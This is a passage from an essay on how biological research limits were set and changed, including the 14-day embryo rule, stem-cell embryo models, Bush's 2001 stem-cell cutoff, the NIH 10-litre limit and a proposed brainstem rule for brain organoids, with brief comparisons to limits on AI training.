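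But the same reasoning could justify moving the limit from 28 days to 40 once laboratories could grow embryos for that long. Those who favour 28 days reply that scientists would have less reason to ask for more, since they can study donated tissue from about that age. This argument supports 28 days better than Harris's 21, which would stop research partway through the black box. Scientists might still ask for more, because donated tissue is scarce and can't show an embryo changing from one day to the next. The onset of sentience would be a firmer stopping point, but it comes months later, and hardly anyone wants research to go that far.

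How the limit changes would also matter. If scientists had carried on past day 14 in 2016 and asked for permission afterwards, the sceptic would have been right about them. They stopped at day 14, and ten years later they still do, although the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that researchers now destroy embryos on that day because the law requires it, and no longer because the embryos would die anyway.

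## Embryo models, stem-cell lines and other cutoffs in biology

A British scientist who has to destroy a human embryo on day 14 can still study the days that follow in an embryo model, a structure researchers grow from stem cells instead of a fertilised egg. The law on embryo research does not cover these models, and some already have features that appear in embryos well after day 14. Elsewhere in biology, products or uses have also emerged that the cutoffs' authors had not planned for.

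### How researchers make embryo models

Embryo models start from pluripotent stem cells, which can multiply indefinitely and turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists take these cells from early embryos or make them by reprogramming adult cells, such as skin cells. *Stem cell-based embryo models as a tool for reproductive biology* explains that researchers make a blastoid, which imitates a blastocyst, by combining precise numbers of pluripotent cells and embryo-supporting cells. A gastruloid imitates the next stage, when the body plan appears. Researchers usually grow one from a clump of pluripotent cells, adding chemical signals at set times.

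Embryo models are much easier to obtain than embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites an estimate that the number of embryos donated to British research fell from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, but a laboratory can grow large numbers of genetically identical models from one cell line. Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, point out that this makes large-scale screening possible, and that models grown from a patient's own cells could show how an inherited disease develops.

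| Model | Age of the embryo it resembles | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Blastoid | 5–6 days | The three cell types of a blastocyst |
| Models with supporting tissues | Up to about 14 days | Early body cells, yolk sac and placenta-like cells |
| Disc-gastruloid (2026) | About 21 days | Neural tube, early gut and a beating heart chamber |
| Trunk-like structure (2025) | 28–35 days | Neural tube and the blocks of tissue that form the spine |

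Yu Leqian's team in Beijing created the disc-gastruloid. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researchers Develop World-first Human Embryo Model for Organ Growth* (2026) describes the tiny device the team built to hold different cells in the positions they would have in an embryo. More than 80 per cent of the models went through the main steps of development, and after seven days their mix of cells closely matched that of a 21-day embryo.

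The trunk-like structure is further along in development but less complete. In *Modelling co-development between the somites and neural tube in human trunk-like structures*, Makwana, Tilley and colleagues (2025) compared the structure's cells with those of real embryos and found that they most closely matched cells from embryos at four to five weeks. The structure has no notochord, the rod that helps to organise the spine.

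### Why a count of days does not fit

Cambridge Reproduction's *Code of Practice* (2024), the British guidance on embryo models, gives several reasons for not counting days. Models don't begin with fertilisation, so they have no day 0. Different models also start at different stages, develop at different speeds, and may skip steps or go through them in a different order.

If a rule counted 14 days from the start of culture, Yu's team would still have had a week left when its disc-gastruloids resembled 21-day embryos. A rule based on the equivalent age of an embryo would have stopped the team much earlier, but it would also stop work on the trunk-like structure, whose cells match those of an older embryo even though most of the embryo is missing.

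If Britain's other test, the appearance of the primitive streak, applied to embryo models, it would cover the disc-gastruloid, which forms a structure like the streak, but not a model that reached a later stage without forming one.

### Review in place of a fixed limit

The British code leaves the length of each experiment to an oversight committee. Researchers must propose the shortest culture time that would answer their question, say how they will end the experiment, and return to the committee if they want more time. They may not put a human embryo model into the womb of a woman or an animal, or grow one to the point where it could survive as an organism.

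Cambridge Reproduction considered a single limit for all models, which many participants in a public dialogue had wanted in some form. One possible basis was the capacity to feel pain. But a medical review had found pain unlikely before 28 weeks of pregnancy, and no model comes close to that stage, so a limit based on pain would have restricted nobody. The code calls its decision not to set a single limit a possible "holding position" that later editions may change. The code is only guidance, so a scientist who ignores it breaks no law, although funders could refuse to support the work and journals could refuse to publish it.

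If experts believed that a model could very probably develop fully in a womb, the code would treat it as an embryo, and the legal limit would apply. Nobody may test this directly, because that would mean putting the model in a womb. Some ethicists have suggested watching whether pig or monkey models can produce live, fertile animals. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, reply that species differ too much in how embryos implant and develop for such results to determine what is allowed with human models.

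In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) tried to draw a firm line by requiring full ethical review only for "integrated" embryo models, which included the cells that form the placenta and other supporting tissues. Scientists had to report other models to a committee, but these did not normally need further review. The society expected that a model would need placental cells to develop far. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues explain in *Stem cell-based embryo models* (2025) that very few models existed when the society wrote the rule, most of them made from mouse cells, and that researchers soon grew highly organised ones without placental cells.

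In August 2025 the society dropped the distinction. ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) requires review of every organised three-dimensional model, however few of an embryo's tissues it contains. Each project must have a time limit based on the stage of development it is studying, and an open-ended project is "never appropriate". The society replaced the old rule after four years because new models did not fit its definition, and it made the new rule stricter.

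The new rule also depends on how embryo models are defined. Organoids, which model a single organ, remain exempt from special review. Yu describes the disc-gastruloid as essentially a complex organoid and expects organs grown from its cells to face far fewer ethical constraints. Clark and colleagues list gastruloids among the models that need review, but Lewis and Holm point out that the guidelines contain no such list and don't define when a partial model becomes an embryo model.

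Lewis and Holm also worry about work split between projects. A laboratory could develop placental tissue in one project and a model of the womb's lining in another, without special review for either, and later combine them with an embryo model. The last step would need approval, but by then most of the work would be done. Foreign buyers similarly evaded the American export limits of the 1990s by linking slower computers. Lewis and Holm want researchers to consult the committee as soon as they plan to combine the parts.

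Scientists can now partly bypass the 14-day limit by using embryo models instead of embryos to study some later events. This relieves some of the pressure for a longer limit but also adds to it, because checking models of later stages would require older embryos.

### The stem-cell cutoff of August 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed that evening. A line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so scientists can share it for years. Starting one meant destroying an embryo, and Congress had banned federal funding for that step. The Clinton administration had planned to pay for research on lines that others created with private money. Bush feared this plan would encourage people to destroy more embryos. He said that for the existing lines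 "the life and death decision has already been made".

This reasoning left Bush much less freedom to choose a cutoff than the Warnock committee had. A stem-cell cutoff one month after Bush's speech would have given laboratories a month to destroy embryos and still qualify for funding. If the government had later moved the date, scientists would also have had reason to create new lines and wait for it to move again.

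Bush said more than 60 lines existed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, eventually listed 78 as eligible, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Some of the others failed to grow, and some owners never shared theirs. Laboratories had grown the available lines in contact with mouse cells, which made the lines less suitable for treating patients. The lines also covered few of the inherited diseases that scientists wanted to study.

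The cutoff applied only to federal money. In 2004 a Harvard team led by Douglas Melton released 17 new lines created with private funds. That November, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research over about ten years, and several other states set up smaller programmes. Universities that worked on both old and new lines had to keep the federally funded work separate, and some bought duplicate equipment. Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to fund research on newer lines, but Bush vetoed both bills.

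In late 2007, scientists in Japan and Wisconsin reported that they had turned human skin cells into pluripotent ones. Supporters of the cutoff argued that researchers no longer needed to destroy embryos. Many researchers still wanted new embryonic lines, partly to find out whether the reprogrammed cells were equivalent to embryonic ones.

President Obama revoked the policy in March 2009, after seven and a half years. The NIH replaced the cutoff date with conditions on how scientists had obtained the embryo. It had to be left over from a couple's fertility treatment, and the couple had to have donated it freely and without payment.

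This change came after the approved lines had turned out to be fewer and less useful than Bush expected, newer lines had kept improving, and voters had elected a president who weighed the moral question differently. It did not result from new evidence about harm. Bush's objection was moral, and no experiment had answered it. MIRI's draft treaty on AI would also exempt what already existed, and it could come under similar pressure.

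### The 10-litre limit on recombinant organisms

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which then copied it as they multiplied. Some of them worried that they might create a new disease. They paused certain experiments in 1974 and discussed the risks at Asilomar in California the next year. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the work it funded.

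The guidelines barred large-scale experiments, such as those with more than 10 litres of culture, if the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product. The stated reason was that organisms are more likely to escape from larger operations. A dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria per litre, and a 1,000-litre tank holds a hundred times as many as the limit allowed. The tank also needs pumps and pipes, which can leak. A 1978 revision broadened the limit, barring cultures above 10 litres unless researchers had thoroughly analysed the inserted DNA and shown that it contained nothing harmful.

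Ten litres was enough for most laboratory research but far too little for manufacturing. In 1978 the new company Genentech and its academic partners produced human insulin in bacteria. The drug company Eli Lilly wanted to sell the insulin, which would require tanks holding thousands of litres. The guidelines did not legally bind companies that took no NIH money, but these companies generally followed them anyway and asked for permission to exceed the limit.

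Meanwhile, scientists were becoming less worried about the bacteria. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that inserted DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic disease. The strain had lived in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in the human gut. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

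The NIH began to approve larger cultures case by case in 1979 and published safety standards for them in 1980. It later left most of these decisions to local biosafety committees. American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982.

This limit changed because companies wanted larger cultures to make insulin and the safety research gave officials a reason to allow them. The 1976 text already allowed exceptions for work of direct benefit to society if researchers used suitable equipment and the NIH's advisory committee approved.

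Under the NIH guidelines, researchers still need their local committee's approval before they grow more than 10 litres of recombinant organisms. The 10-litre limit was once a near-ban, but it is now a threshold for review and no longer prevents researchers from making a useful product.

Scientists could gather much of the evidence without breaking the limit. For example, they did not need a 1,000-litre tank to test whether the bacteria could infect a mouse. A ceiling on AI training would make such evidence harder to get, because nobody could test a model trained beyond it.

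### A limit for brain organoids

Neural organoids are brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, usually no more than a few millimetres across. They can show how human brain diseases develop and might replace some animal experiments. The ISSCR guidelines exempt them from special review because there is no biological evidence that they are conscious or can feel pain.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch wants a rule in place before that changes. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), he uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about it to design precautions. Under his "brainstem rule", an organoid becomes a candidate if it develops a working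 brainstem or is connected to one, or to an artificial substitute, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles.

Birch chose the brainstem because scientists who disagree about consciousness agree that the brainstem is important. Some think the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, can produce simple feelings by itself. Others think feelings arise in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but that the brainstem has to switch the cortex on. On either view, a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing, which is why doctors may remove organs from brain-dead donors. In 2024 Birch knew of no organoid with a working brainstem.

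Size would be easier to measure but much less informative. A bee has about a million neurons, some organoids have a similar number, and researchers hope to grow organoids with ten million. But the human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, and there is no evidence that it produces conscious experience. People born without one have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. A limit on neuron count would therefore have the same weakness as a limit on training compute, since it would measure how much tissue there is and not what the tissue can do.

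Age limits for organoids have a similar problem. In 2019 Trujillo and colleagues reported keeping organoids alive for ten months and recording bursts of coordinated electrical activity that grew stronger over time. A statistical model they had trained to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain waves also estimated the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. Birch calls the result a wake-up call but stresses that the organoids were tiny pieces of cortex without a brainstem or blood supply. He would worry much more about an organoid of the same age connected to an animal's brainstem. Another team has already grown organoids beside a mouse's spinal cord and seen them make its muscles contract.

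If an organoid crosses Birch's line, he suggests that the response could be either a temporary or indefinite ban on that type of organoid, or a licensing system like the one for animal experiments, in which researchers have to show that the likely benefits justify the possible suffering. He also accepts that an organoid might become a candidate in some other way, for example if evidence grew for a theory that gives the brainstem a smaller role.

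No regulator appears to have adopted the brainstem rule, so nobody knows whether it would last under pressure. It should suit new kinds of organoid better than a neuron count would, because it depends on what the tissue does. It would be harder to enforce than the 14-day limit, because an inspector would have to decide whether electrical recordings showed sleep and waking, and researchers could disagree with that decision.
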